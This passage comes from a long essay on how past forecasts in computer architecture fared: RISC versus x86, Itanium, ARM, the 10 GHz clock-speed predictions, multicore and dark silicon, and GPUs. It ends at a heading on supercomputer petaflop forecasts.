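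Vector IRAM and Raw did not take over general-purpose computing, but similar ideas succeeded elsewhere. GPUs work much as vector units do, and since the P100 in 2016, NVIDIA's fastest datacenter products have had their main memory in stacks of DRAM beside the processor, in the same package but not on the same chip. Anant Agarwal, one of Raw's designers, helped found Tilera, which began selling a chip with 64 tiles in 2007. Several makers of AI chips now use grids of small processors with their own memory.

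One forecast from this period got the architecture right but the speed badly wrong. In *Microprocessors*, a talk from about 2000, Sohi predicted that a typical chip of 2010 would have four to eight general-purpose processing engines, as the main desktop and server lines did. Sohi also predicted that it would run a sequential program 50 to 60 times faster than chips at the time of the talk. That requires growth of about 48 to 51 percent a year, close to the 52 percent that Burger gives for the fastest period of growth. At the 20 percent that Burger gives for the later period, speed increases only about sixfold in ten years. Sohi listed power first among the new constraints, but expected processors to split sequential programs into speculative threads and run them on several cores at once. Mainstream chips never did this on any scale, so the extra cores did little for a program written to run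 on one.

### Did the field fail?

The seven articles should not all be counted as the same kind of failed forecast. Burger and Goodman had asked each group to argue for a design, and most were developing the one they described. Smith and Vajapeyam predicted that theirs would be widely used. Patt and colleagues argued that one large processor per chip was the right choice for performance, provided that design tools, compilers and algorithms improved. They could be wrong about those improvements without misjudging the market.

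As a group, the contributors predicted the outcome well. Two of the seven ideas became standard, and the articles correctly agreed that future chips would have large on-chip memories. Burger and Goodman were "certain" that the first billion-transistor processor would use many of the ideas in the issue. Intel's first, the Itanium 2 of 2006, combined several of them, though "many" was an overstatement. It had two cores, each of which switched between two threads, and 24 megabytes of third-level cache. At the usual six transistors per bit, that cache accounts for about 1.2 billion of the chip's 1.72 billion transistors.

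Including the winner was a modest achievement, however, because the proposals ranged from slightly modified processors to a grid of 128 tiles. The contributors were much less successful at ranking the options. Four of the seven proposals relied on one large processor, counting the multithreaded one. Patt and colleagues argued that putting several processors on a chip divided the machine in the wrong place, since the processors would compete for the same limited connections to memory. Lipasti and Shen doubted that there would be enough multithreaded software to create a mainstream market for either multicore or multithreaded chips. Smith and Vajapeyam objected that a chip multiprocessor would not solve the decades-old problem of writing parallel programs. They were right, but the design won anyway. The proposals would have taught a company choosing among them in 1997 a good deal about each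 design's weaknesses, but not much about which weakness would matter most.

The seven designs did not include the industry's favourite, IA-64, a new instruction set from Intel and Hewlett-Packard. Kozyrakis and Patterson added it to their comparison in 1998 and said people expected it to dominate the market for high-performance processors within a few years.

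## Forecasts that a new instruction set would replace x86

IA-64 was the second serious challenger to x86, the instruction set of Intel's PC processors since the 8086 in 1978. Around 1990, many experts had expected the first challenger, a group of simpler instruction sets known as RISC (reduced instruction set computing), to replace x86. There were good engineering arguments for both challengers, and few engineers admired x86. In a panel discussion published in *Microprocessor Hits and Misses* (Halfhill, 2008), former Intel engineer John Wharton recalled that the company had specified x86 in three weeks because a more ambitious project was running late.

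### The case for RISC

An x86 instruction can be one to fifteen bytes long, so a processor must partly decode it to find where the next one begins. This makes it harder to start several at once. Many x86 instructions also combine arithmetic with reading or writing memory, and the original set has only eight general registers, the small, fast slots that hold the numbers in use. In a typical RISC design, every instruction is four bytes long, only loads and stores access memory, and there are about 32 registers. Such a processor is easier to pipeline, and by 1990 several companies were selling RISC workstations that were faster than PCs with Intel processors.

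In January 1992 Andrew Tanenbaum, a professor in Amsterdam who studied operating systems, criticised Linus Torvalds, a student in Helsinki, for writing his new operating system, Linux, for Intel's 386 processor. O'Reilly's *The Tanenbaum-Torvalds Debate* (1999) reprints the exchange. Tanenbaum wrote that RISC chips would "gradually take over from the 80x86 line" and run old PC programs by interpreting them in software. The next day he predicted that in five years everyone would be running GNU, a free operating system then in development, on a "200 MIPS, 64M SPARCstation-5". Sun Microsystems made the SPARCstation workstations, which used its RISC instruction set, SPARC.

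| | Tanenbaum's forecast for 1997 | Ordinary new PC in 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 200 MIPS | about 300 MIPS |
| Memory | 64 MB | 16 to 32 MB |
| Instruction set | SPARC | x86 |
| Operating system | GNU | Windows 95 |

The PC's speed is an estimate for a 200 MHz Pentium, scaled up from the 100 MIPS of the first Pentiums, which ran at 60 and 66 MHz. By that estimate, Tanenbaum's figure for speed was a third too low, or less than a year behind if speed doubled every 18 months. His figure for memory was two to four times too high. MIPS is an especially crude measure here, since a RISC instruction often does less work than an x86 instruction. Tanenbaum also made the forecast during an argument, not in a published study. Still, his numbers were reasonable, but he was wrong about both the machine and the software. Sun did release a SPARCstation 5 in 1994, but it remained a workstation for professionals.

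### Numbers and winners in the early 1990s

Later that year, six industry experts gave more careful forecasts at a conference. Gwennap (1992) reported in *Microprocessor Developments Beyond 1995* that they were in "surprising agreement" about the typical high-end processor of 1996. They expected it to run at 250 to 300 MHz, start four to six instructions per cycle, complete 2 to 2.5 of them on ordinary integer programs, and have about 64 kilobytes of cache on the chip. Dick Sites, who had helped design Digital's new Alpha processor, expected 400 to 500 MHz and at least 256 kilobytes of cache.

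In 1996 Intel's Pentium Pro ran at 200 MHz and completed about two instructions per cycle, by Yu's figures. Its processor chip had only 16 kilobytes of cache, with a larger cache on a second chip in the same package. Digital's fastest Alpha reached 500 MHz, could start four instructions per cycle and had 112 kilobytes of cache. The panel's forecast of clock speed fell between the two. Sites was right about the clock speed of his own company's chips, but not about their cache.

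The RISC companies on the panel expected x86 to fall further behind, while Intel and Cyrix, which also made x86 chips, expected it to catch up. Intel's Pat Gelsinger admitted that decoding x86 was "really nasty", but added that "it's out to win the architecture war". Intel and Cyrix were closer to the truth. When the Pentium Pro appeared in late 1995, it briefly led the RISC chips on a standard test of integer programs, though it still trailed them on calculations with fractional numbers.

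None of the six expected a completely new architecture to succeed before 2000, and they were right. But as Gwennap pointed out, they represented the existing architectures and could hardly have answered otherwise.

The trade newsletter *Microprocessor Report*, which published Gwennap's article, forecast both computing power and architecture. *Fantastic Forecasts* (1997), from its publisher MicroDesign Resources, reviewed those predictions. In May 1993 the newsletter had predicted that by the end of the decade processors would have features smaller than 0.2 microns, clocks faster than 500 MHz and 50 million transistors. Chips had passed all three marks by 1999. The newsletter was less reliable at predicting which architectures would succeed. In 1988 it correctly expected Intel's 386 family to dominate PCs for at least a few years, but it also picked Motorola's 88000 as the leading high-end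 RISC processor and expected it to eclipse SPARC. The 88000 soon failed. At the Hot Chips panel twenty years later, David Patterson, a RISC pioneer, said he had completely forgotten that Motorola made a RISC processor.

Intel's own roadmap was also partly right and partly wrong. In September 1989 Dave House, the vice president who forecast the 686, also predicted that the 586 would appear in 1993 with four million transistors. It arrived in March 1993 as the Pentium, with 3.3 million by MicroDesign Resources' count. In his forecast, the 786, due around 2000, was the four-processor Micro 2000 chip.

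By 1997 MicroDesign Resources believed that the 786 in House's 1989 roadmap would be Merced, the first IA-64 chip. It expected the roadmap's date to be about right but the other details to be "quite different". Intel's main processor in late 2000 was instead the Pentium 4, a single x86 processor. House had been wrong about what the chip would contain, but he had presented the whole roadmap as a continuation of the 386 family, which was more accurate than the 1997 prediction of a move to IA-64.

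### How x86 caught up

x86 survived technically because its designers stopped executing x86 instructions directly. Suppose a program adds a register to a number in memory and stores the result there. That is one x86 instruction, but a Pentium Pro splits it into simple internal operations that load the number, add to it and store the result. These operations resemble RISC instructions. The processor can start each one as soon as its inputs are ready, even if earlier operations are still waiting, and then put the results back in program order. It also assigns the eight registers that the program can name to a larger pool of hidden ones, so two unrelated uses of the same register do not delay each other.

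Translation takes extra circuitry, but that circuitry took up a smaller share of the chip as transistor counts rose. A hypothetical translator of one million transistors would fill 18 percent of the Pentium Pro's 5.5 million but only about 2 percent of the Pentium 4's 42 million. The growth in transistor counts, which forecasters had predicted so well, was thus eroding RISC's main advantage, simplicity. RISC chips were also becoming more complicated. According to *Beyond RISC* (1996), the latest processors owed their performance gains to changes that were "decidedly not RISC".

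The varying length of x86 instructions even had a benefit. Mark Bluhm of Cyrix told the 1992 panel that they averaged 2.5 bytes, so programs took up less cache than they would with four-byte instructions.

The commercial reason was the x86 software that customers already owned. RISC supporters understood how much existing software mattered. In 1989 Roger Ross, whose company made SPARC chips, declared that SPARC had won because developers had spent more than a billion dollars on software for it, and no other RISC came close. Software investment was a good test, but Ross compared SPARC only with other RISCs, not with x86. In June 1991 the analyst Nick Tredennick predicted that as engineering software became available on PCs, these cheaper machines would take sales from workstations and force the workstation companies into niches such as servers. This was happening by 1997.

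A rival to x86 also had to satisfy Yu's 1996 rule that incompatible hardware must be at least twice as fast. Burger gives a rate of 52 percent a year for the fastest period of growth. At that rate, a processor family doubles its speed in about 20 months, so a rival designed to be twice as fast would lose its lead if it arrived 20 months late. In 2008, Gelsinger drew much the same lesson from the contest with RISC, telling reporters that a better design had to be better "in a sustained way", according to InternetNews.

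### Itanium

By the early 1990s Intel had a separate reason to consider a new instruction set. A 32-bit address can identify only 2³² bytes of memory, or four gigabytes, and large servers would soon need more. Intel considered extending x86 to 64 bits but judged it uneconomic. Hewlett-Packard was looking for a successor to its own RISC processors. It thought the hardware for finding instructions that could run in parallel was becoming too complex, and wanted the compiler to find them instead.

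In the design that became IA-64, the compiler packs instructions into bundles of three and marks which ones are independent, so the processor can run those in parallel without checking for dependencies itself. In an internal contest at Hewlett-Packard in 1993, this approach performed more than twice as well in simulation as a RISC rival, which would have satisfied Yu's rule. Hewlett-Packard and Intel announced their partnership in June 1994 and later named the processor Itanium.

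In October 1997 the newsletter's founder, Slater (1997), wrote under the headline "Game Over" that Intel seemed bound to dominate workstations and servers too. Sun was the last big holdout, and Slater argued that IA-64 did not have to be a breakthrough, only "pretty good", though he allowed that the approach might have a fundamental flaw. ARN's *IA-64 to overtake RISC* reported that the market-research firm IDC expected IA-64 to have 22.2 percent of the servers shipped in 2002, ahead of 8.8 percent for all RISC chips. Even in 2007, Itanium's share was about 0.6 percent, or 55,000 servers out of nearly nine million.

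IDC also forecast sales in dollars, and kept revising them downwards:

| Target year | When IDC made the forecast | Forecast sales | Actual sales | Forecast ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | before the launch | $15 billion | $55 million a year (third-quarter rate) | about 270 |
| 2004 | 2000 | $28 billion | $1.4 billion | 20 |
| 2009 | 2006 | $6.6 billion | roughly $3.7 billion | 1.8 |

The first forecast comes from EE Journal's *Too Big to Fail* (2011), which also gives a figure of about $37 billion for 2002. In Itanium's first full quarter, manufacturers sold fewer than 500 servers for $13.7 million, according to NT Compatible's *Itanium sales off to a slow start*. The Register's *Intel and IDC at odds over Itanium's future* (2004) gives the $28 billion forecast. *Customer Perceptions of the Future of Itanium* (Bailey, Del Prete and colleagues, 2006) gives IDC's other two figures,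 for actual sales in 2004 and expected sales in 2009. The figure for actual sales in 2009 is estimated from Hewlett-Packard's sales, which made up nearly all of the market.

These forecasts were numerical, but they missed by far more than any of Intel's forecasts for transistors or speed. Their accuracy depended on whether customers would adopt one particular design, so IDC was in effect forecasting architecture, with a dollar figure attached. The errors shrank once IDC had real sales to extrapolate from, but its 2006 forecast was still nearly double actual sales only three years later.

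Itanium's first problem was that it was late. Markoff and Lohr (2002) reported in *Intel's Huge Bet Turns Iffy* that Intel had originally planned it for late 1997, but it reached customers in 2001, having cost an estimated $5 billion. At a growth rate of 52 percent a year, processor speed more than quadruples in three and a half years, so a chip designed to be twice as fast as its rivals would arrive less than half as fast. The first Itanium was slower than Intel's own Pentiums, and it ran existing x86 programs poorly.

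The other weakness was the compiler, which has to arrange the instructions before the program runs, when it can't know whether data will be in the cache or will take a hundred cycles or more to arrive from main memory. A processor that reorders instructions as it runs can do other work while it waits. O'Callahan (2016), a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University during Itanium's development, recalls "massive skepticism" there that the approach would cope with real programs. This recollection dates from long after Itanium had failed, so it doesn't show how common such doubts were. But some people in the industry reportedly hid their doubts for fear of Intel, so the published forecasts may have been more optimistic than private opinion.

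Intel's smaller rival AMD then extended x86 to 64 bits, which Intel had judged uneconomic, in a chip called the Opteron. According to Markoff and Lohr, the extension took only 2 to 3 percent more silicon. In the second quarter of 2004, manufacturers shipped 60,000 Opteron servers and 5,665 Itanium servers, but the Itanium servers cost so much more that they brought in more revenue, $319 million against $191 million according to The Register's *Itanium sales fall $13.4bn shy of $14bn forecast* (2004). Intel adopted AMD's extension the same year. Intel then took over most of the server market, as Slater's main forecast had said it would, but unexpectedly did so with x86. Intel shipped its last Itaniums in 2021, and Corbet (2023) reported that Linux had dropped support for them.

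### ARM and the return of RISC

After Itanium, x86 looked permanent. In April 2005 the programmer Evan Jones wrote in *Billion Transistor CPU Architectures* that "the market won't support anything that is not x86", though he hoped he was wrong. Two months later Apple announced that it would move its Macs from PowerPC, a RISC design, to Intel. In 2008 Gelsinger expected Intel's architecture to spread everywhere, from tiny embedded chips to supercomputers. At the Hot Chips panel that summer, Patterson also thought x86 would last "for the rest of our lives", but he did not expect it to be used everywhere. He pointed out that the iPhone had no x86 chip and said he thought it never would.

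Patterson was right. The iPhone uses ARM, a RISC instruction set that the British company Acorn introduced in 1985. ARM processors used little power, and the company that took over the design licensed it to other chipmakers instead of selling chips. Phones didn't need to run existing PC programs, so x86's greatest advantage mattered little. Sun's Dave Ditzel, a member of the 1992 panel, had foreseen part of this. He expected most microprocessors of the late 1990s to go into portable machines, with battery life driving their design. The shift came later than he predicted, and Sun was not the company that benefited.

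ARM now runs nearly all smartphones. Apple, which began moving its Macs to ARM in 2020 and has since finished, sold 9.2 percent of the world's personal computers in 2025. Other companies also sell ARM laptops, but most PCs still use x86. Arm, the company that owns the ARM instruction set, said in 2025 that it expected to account for about half of the computing power shipped that year to the largest cloud companies. Arm has a commercial interest in that estimate, which covers only the biggest buyers, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft all design ARM server chips, and NVIDIA's GB300 pairs its GPUs with an ARM processor.

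Most of these buyers did not need Yu's twofold gain. When Amazon introduced its second ARM server chip, it promised up to 40 percent better performance for the price than comparable x86 machines. Cloud companies control much of their own software and can recompile it. Linux, which Tanenbaum had criticised for being tied to Intel's chips, already ran on ARM. Apple supplied a program that translated old x86 applications, much as Tanenbaum had expected RISC machines to do. Yu's rule described customers for whom changing software was expensive, and it weakened as that cost fell (a later section covers lock-in more generally).

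Tanenbaum wrote "gradually" and set no deadline, and RISC has long led in the number of processors sold. But the forecast that gave a date was about ordinary computers in 1997, and nearly thirty years later x86 still has most of that market. The forecasters also misjudged which companies would succeed and why. They expected faster workstation chips to move down into the PC, but SPARC, Alpha and Hewlett-Packard's RISC line all faded. ARM came up from phones, where low power mattered more than speed, and it was not among the ten entries on *Microprocessor Report*'s 1988 list of likely winners and losers.

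## Clock speeds and the thousand-core chip, 2000 to 2010

Low power consumption helped ARM win the phone market. In PCs and servers, power consumption stopped clock speeds from rising around 2004, three years after the chip industry had forecast another fifteen years of growth. In most of the cases so far, forecasters judged hardware trends better than designs. Here the trend forecast failed badly, and engineers then made new forecasts about design.

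### Ten gigahertz and beyond

In December 2000, a month after launching the 1.5 GHz Pentium 4, Intel said it would build 10 GHz processors within five to ten years. *Intel Keeps Up with Big Blue in Chip Race* (Bekker, 2000) reported that they would have more than 400 million transistors and run on less than one volt. The Pentium 4 needed about 1.7 volts, according to IT World Canada's *Intel engineers boast world's fastest transistor*. The following June, Intel (2001) forecast processors with a billion transistors running at nearly 20 GHz, again on less than one volt, in about 2007.

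The industry's roadmap, by 2001 an international effort with 839 contributing experts, was more cautious. *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001), or ITRS, gave a clock speed of 1.7 GHz for 2001, 11.5 GHz for 2010 and 28.8 GHz for 2016. Clock speeds had recently been doubling every two years, but the roadmap's figures up to 2010 implied a doubling about every three.

Kahng (2002), who chaired the roadmap's design group, explained in *ITRS-2001 Overview* that only half of the past gains in clock speed had come from faster transistors. The other half had come from dividing the pipeline into shorter stages, and those stages were nearing their minimum length. Kahng therefore expected slower growth, with "no more doubling" of the clock with each generation of chips.

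The table compares these forecasts with Intel's Pentium 4 of 2004, Core 2 Extreme of 2007 and Core i7-980X of 2010.

| Target year | Forecast by | Made in | Forecast | Actual | Forecast ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | ITRS | 2001 | 3.99 GHz | 3.8 GHz | 1.05 |
| 2007 | ITRS | 2001 | 6.74 GHz | 3.0 GHz | 2.2 |
| 2007 | Intel | 2001 | nearly 20 GHz | 3.0 GHz | 6.7 |
| 2010 | Intel | 2000 | 10 GHz | 3.33 GHz | 3.0 |
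| 2010 | ITRS | 2001 | 11.5 GHz | 3.33 GHz | 3.5 |
| 2010 | 1994 roadmap | 1994 | over 2 GHz | 3.33 GHz | about 0.6 |

In 2010, IBM sold a mainframe processor that ran at 5.2 GHz. The 2001 ITRS had forecast 2.2 times that speed. The 1994 roadmap came closer, although it forecast 16 years ahead instead of nine.

For a few years the higher forecasts looked right. Design & Reuse (2001) reported that chipmakers were reaching the 2.1 GHz that the 1999 edition had forecast for 2001, and the 2001 edition's forecast for 2004 was only 5 percent too high. The book chapter *Clocking Multi-GHz Systems*, written when the fastest chips ran slightly above 3 GHz, still forecast 10 GHz within five years.

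This miss is hard to express in years because clock speeds had stopped doubling, so the formula has no sensible doubling time to use. A factor of 3.5 is 1.8 doublings, or about six years at the roadmap's rate. In 2008, Pat Gelsinger recalled making his own "bold prediction" of 10 GHz and guessed that it would come true about 20 years late, according to InternetNews. Intel's fastest desktop chip of 2024 reached 6.2 GHz, but only in short bursts.

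The errors in the ITRS are partly excusable, because its tables listed what the industry needed to achieve, including goals that nobody yet knew how to reach. Kahng named "requirement" versus "prediction" as one of the tensions in the project. Intel's announcements, however, were forecasts of what it would build.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

Under Dennard scaling, engineers lowered the supply voltage each time they shrank the transistor, which kept the chip's power constant. They had to stop lowering it because of how a transistor switches. A transistor turns on when the voltage at its gate passes a threshold, and it switches faster the further the supply voltage exceeds that threshold. Engineers who lower the supply voltage must therefore lower the threshold too, or the transistor slows down.

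A transistor that is off still lets a little current through, however, and this leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls:

$$I_{\text{leak}} \propto 10^{-V_T/S}$$

Here $V_T$ is the threshold voltage, and S is the reduction in threshold that multiplies leakage by ten. In a conventional transistor at room temperature, S cannot be less than about 60 millivolts, however small the transistor is.

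In the version of the roadmap that Kahng presented, the threshold voltage had to fall from 0.19 volts in 2001 to 0.021 volts in 2010, while leakage in a transistor of a given width rose 300-fold. Leakage would therefore rise tenfold for every 68 millivolts the threshold fell, which is close to the physical limit. The roadmap projected this increase even though its 2010 target already assumed transistors nearly as good as physics allows.

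Shekhar Borkar, who directed circuit research at Intel, warned in *Getting Gigascale Chips* (ACM Queue, 2003) that if Intel kept doubling the logic on each chip, leakage power alone would reach several hundred watts after the 90-nanometre generation. Leakage was already approaching half of a chip's total power. Beyond half, Borkar argued, lowering the voltage further makes no sense because the extra leakage cancels the power saved.

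A second kind of leakage came from the gate's insulating layer, which has to get thinner as the transistor shrinks. Borkar (2004), in *Gigascale Integration*, showed a layer 1.2 nanometres thick in Intel's 90-nanometre transistors, thin enough for electrons to tunnel through. Intel (2007) announced new materials for the gate and its insulation, which reduced this leakage but did not remove the 60-millivolt limit on the first kind.

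### One generation in numbers

According to Borkar, a 2003 Pentium 4 ran at 3.2 GHz on 1.4 volts and used about 75 watts. The table applies one generation of shrinking to this chip, using the formula for switching power, CV²f, and the same scaling factors as before. For simplicity, it treats all 75 watts as switching power.

| | Chip of 2003 | Voltage falls 30% | Voltage stays the same | Voltage and power stay the same |
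|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 1 | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Supply voltage | 1.4 V | 0.98 V | 1.4 V | 1.4 V |
| Clock speed | 3.2 GHz | 4.5 GHz | 4.5 GHz | 2.3 GHz |
| Power | 75 W | 75 W | 150 W | 75 W |

Since the chip's area is unchanged, keeping the voltage the same doubles the heat per square millimetre. A designer who cannot remove more heat has to slow the clock by nearly 30 percent or leave some transistors idle.

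Designers had departed from the ideal well before 2003. *2001 Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (Allan, Edenfeld and colleagues, 2002) noted that voltage had historically fallen by only 15 percent per generation, while clock speeds had doubled. By the same formula, a chip that used all its new transistors for logic would have doubled its power with each generation (2 × 0.7 × 0.85² × 2 ≈ 2). Designers could tolerate that when processors used a few watts, but not when they used 75.

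The calculation can be extended to the roadmap's 11.5 GHz, using a 45-nanometre chip, three generations after the 2003 Pentium 4. At 1.4 volts, a chip of the same area running at 11.5 GHz would use about 740 watts, but the roadmap allowed 218 watts for 2010. At the roadmap's 0.6 volts, it would use about 136 watts. Leakage aside, the clock and power forecasts were therefore consistent, but both depended on a voltage that chips could not reach. The laptop Core 2 processors of 2006, for example, ran at slightly over one volt.

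The forecasters knew that power and heat were a danger. The ITRS projected that within 15 years high-performance processors would use 25 times the power their packages could handle, unless designers found a way to prevent it. In November 2001, five months after its 20 GHz forecast, Intel announced a new transistor structure to reduce leakage and heat. Gerald Marcyk, who ran Intel's components research, told reporters that power, heat and leakage were "fundamental problems". His goal was still a chip with 25 times the transistors and ten times the speed at the same power, according to Scoop's *Breakthrough In Chip Transistor Design* (2001). Having overcome earlier obstacles to shrinking transistors, engineers expected to solve these problems too.

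### Transistors kept coming

Transistors nevertheless kept getting smaller. In August 2004, Intel (2004) reported functioning memory chips with more than half a billion transistors, made on its next manufacturing process, and said it was still introducing a new process every two years. When Intel forecast 20 GHz chips in June 2001, it also planned to start making 45-nanometre chips in about 2007. It had working prototypes in January 2007 and began selling the chips that November. It also reached a billion transistors a year early, with the Itanium 2 of 2006. The 2001 forecasts were therefore right about the manufacturing process, slightly low for the number of transistors, and too high by a factor of nearly seven for clock speed.

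The ITRS forecast of transistor counts did well too:

| Year | ITRS forecast for a large processor | Actual chip | Forecast ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 439 million | 410 million (Itanium 2) | 1.07 |
| 2006 | 878 million | 1.72 billion (Itanium 2) | 0.51 |
| 2010 | 2.21 billion | 2.3 billion (Xeon X7560) | 0.96 |

The close match for 2010 was partly luck. The roadmap assumed a chip of 310 square millimetres, but the Xeon measured 684, so its transistors were less than half as densely packed as forecast. At the usual rate of doubling, that is an error of about two years, still much smaller than the error in the clock forecast, which never came true.

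### From two cores to a thousand

Engineers now had twice as many transistors every two years but could not use them to run one program much faster. The obvious alternative was to use more processors. In slides from 2004, Borkar calculated the effect of replacing a block of logic with two copies, each running at half the frequency and half the voltage. Each copy uses 0.5² × 0.5, or one-eighth, of the original power, so the pair does the same work using a quarter of the power and twice the area.

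This works only if the job can be split in two and only while the voltage can be halved. Designers could make that trade once, starting from 1.4 volts, but not in every generation.

Many people nevertheless expected the number of cores to double with the number of transistors. *Scaling to the End of Silicon* (Burger, 2005) estimated that a chip with room for 32 simple processors at 90 nanometres could hold about 1,000 at 17 nanometres. This follows from geometry, since (90/17)² is about 28, and 28 times 32 is about 900. In December 2006 a Berkeley group that included David Patterson published *The Landscape of Parallel Computing Research*, which urged designers to aim for thousands of simple cores per chip. Borkar published *Thousand Core Chips* the following year.

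The easiest forecast to check also dates from 2007. In *Microprocessors in the Era of Terascale Integration*, Borkar, Jouppi and Stenstrom wrote that the industry's plans would lead to as many as hundreds of cores on a chip within ten years, each able to start a handful of instructions at once. In 2017, Intel's main desktop line had up to six cores, its largest standard server chip had 28, and AMD's had 32. If "hundreds" means at least 200, the forecast was more than six times too high for servers and more than 30 times too high for desktops. Intel's Xeon Phi, a processor for scientific computing, came closest with up to 72 cores, but Intel soon discontinued it. In 2024, seven years after the forecast's target date, AMD introduced a 192-core server processor that combined many small chips in one package.

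Borkar and colleagues understood that software was the main obstacle. Most programs ran as a single thread, and compilers could automatically divide only a small fraction of them into multiple threads. They cited a study in which researchers could keep no more than a handful of cores busy, even after analysing and rewriting standard test programs and using hardware that let threads run ahead speculatively. They hoped that programmers would be less reluctant to rewrite their code once multicore chips were everywhere, and that new languages would help.

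They also described a problem with the hardware's power use. A small core does more work per watt than a large one, but many of a large core's circuits are idle at any moment. A chip full of small cores has more transistors switching in every cycle, so it can use more power in total even though each calculation takes less energy.

### Dark silicon

Burger asked in 2005 how many of a future chip's five billion transistors could be switched on at once. He helped answer that question in *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling* (Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues, 2011), which estimated how fast multicore chips could become over five more generations, from 45 to 8 nanometres. "Dark silicon" is the part of a chip that has to stay switched off to keep the chip within its power limit.

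They built their estimate from three models. One described how transistors would improve. For this they used two sets of figures, an optimistic one from the 2010 edition of the roadmap and a conservative one from Borkar. Another model described the best available cores. From measurements of 20 Intel and AMD processors, they worked out the smallest area A(q) and the lowest power P(q) needed for a core of speed q. The last model combined the cores into a chip. In its simplest form, with N identical cores, the number of cores is

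$$N = \min\left(\frac{\text{chip area}}{A(q)},\ \frac{\text{chip power}}{P(q)}\right)$$

and by Amdahl's law the speedup is

$$\frac{1}{\dfrac{1-f}{s} + \dfrac{f}{N s}}$$

where f is the fraction of the program that can run in parallel and s is the speed of one core relative to a core of 2008. The full version also accounted for caches and memory bandwidth. The researchers held the area and power of the cores at those of a four-core Intel chip of 2008, 111 square millimetres and 125 watts. They then tried every type of core in several arrangements, and kept the fastest for each of 12 parallel test programs.

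A rough example shows why power mattered more than area. After five generations, a core takes up about 1/32 of its original area, so a chip that held four cores has room for 128. On the conservative figures, though, each core still uses 22 percent of its original power, so the chip can run only about 18 at full speed (4 ÷ 0.22), and the other 110 have to stay off. With more efficient cores, the model produced better results than this, but power still limited them.

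| | Optimistic figures | Conservative figures |
|---|---|---|
| Clock speed per generation | + 31% | + 6% |
| Power per core per generation | − 35% | − 23% |
| Year of the 8-nanometre chip | 2024 | 2018 |
| Average speedup over the 2008 chip | 7.9 | 3.7 |
| Speedup if performance doubled each generation | 32 | 32 |

Even on the optimistic figures, 21 percent of the chip would be dark at 22 nanometres and more than half at 8. Raising the power budget to as much as 500 watts still left eight of the 12 programs running no more than ten times faster, because too little of their work could run in parallel. A later version of the study, *Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era* (2013), found that the best chip at 8 nanometres would have 442 cores but that 35 cores would deliver 90 percent of its speed, which meant few customers would pay for the rest.

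Intel's mainstream desktop processors stayed at four cores from 2007 until 2017, much as this analysis would suggest. But weak competition had probably held the number down too, along with power and software. After AMD launched competitive eight-core desktop chips in 2017, Intel went from four cores to eight in less than two years. The assumption of fixed power failed for servers. AMD's 192-core processor can use 500 watts, and its buyers run thousands of separate jobs at once, which suits a large number of cores. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues had warned that the multicore era might last only nine years, until 2014. That was too pessimistic for servers, though close for desktops over the next few years.

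### The parallel chip that succeeded

Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues pointed out that NVIDIA's Fermi GPU, already on sale, had 512 cores, while their model's results were typically fewer than 64 cores for designs like ordinary processors and fewer than 256 for designs like GPUs. They attributed the difference to GPU makers letting power rise and designing for graphics instead of general programs. When they tried their method on ray tracing, which draws images by following rays of light, the result was 4,864 cores at 8 nanometres, with only 8 percent of the chip dark.

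By then researchers had been using GPUs for calculations other than graphics for several years, but they had to write each one as a drawing task. In November 2006 NVIDIA introduced the GeForce 8800 and CUDA, a system for writing general programs for GPUs in a version of C, and it released CUDA to programmers in 2007. The top GeForce 8800 model had 128 arithmetic units running at 1.35 GHz, a lower clock speed than the first Pentium 4's.

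A GPU saves power by making many arithmetic units share the circuits that fetch and decode instructions, and it isn't designed to run any single thread quickly. This design suits work in which f is very close to 1. For other work the advantage is small. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues estimated that on their 12 test programs an NVIDIA GPU would be four times as fast on average as a four-core Intel processor, and 12 times as fast at best. They forecast that by 2024 GPU-like chips would gain only a factor of 2.7, compared with 7.9 for designs like ordinary processors.

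GPUs also made a 2003 forecast of total speed look much better. Borkar expected processors to reach a trillion instructions per second by 2010. Intel's Core i7-980X, released that year, had six cores that could each complete about four instructions per cycle at 3.33 GHz, or 80 billion per second in total. For ordinary processors, then, the forecast was about 12 times too high. But NVIDIA's fastest Fermi card of 2010 could perform 1.6 trillion arithmetic operations per second. The comparison is rough because an operation is not the same as an instruction, but Borkar did expect special-purpose hardware to supply part of the total.

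Burger's 2005 slides include a design for 2012 with 256 small processors running at 8 GHz and performing two trillion arithmetic operations per second. In 2012 NVIDIA sold a graphics card that performed about three trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers, and a scientific version that performed 1.3 trillion on 64-bit numbers. The forecast total was about right, but the real chips ran at about 1 GHz or less, so Burger's clock speed was at least eight times too high. His number of processors was too low by a similar factor if each arithmetic unit counts as one.

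Whether the thousand-core chip ever arrived depends on what counts as a core. NVIDIA counts each arithmetic unit as a core, so by its count a 2012 graphics card had 1,536. The forecasters of 2005 to 2007 mostly meant complete processors that fetch their own instructions. By that stricter count, Fermi had 16 cores, each with 32 arithmetic units, and NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra of 2025 has 160, with 20,480 arithmetic units in total.

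The forecasters correctly expected nearly all further growth in speed to come from parallelism, and they were roughly right about how much parallel arithmetic a chip could hold, but they wrongly expected the main processor to supply it and ordinary software to be rewritten to use it. Computers kept a processor with a few fast cores for existing programs, and buyers with suitable work added a GPU. In 2007, Borkar and colleagues had described a similar design, a chip with one large core for sequential work and many small ones for the rest, but as one of several ways to save power. The GPU, which took over the parallel work, came from a different industry, where sales to video game players had funded its development since the 1990s.

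## Supercomputers: the petaflop forecasts of the 1990s and the exaflop forecast of 2008

Graphics chips and game consoles also changed the design of supercomputers, the room-sized machines that governments and universities use to simulate weapons, weather and molecules. Forecasts about these machines are unusually easy to check because the TOP500 project has published a list of the 500 fastest twice a year since June 1993. The list ranks them by their speed on Linpack, a program that solves a huge set of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. People in the field also set round-number targets, first a petaflop (10¹⁵ FLOP/s) and then an exaflop (10¹⁸ FLOP/s). Years before each was reached, they forecast when it would happen and what kind of machine would do it.

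### Twenty years to a petaflop

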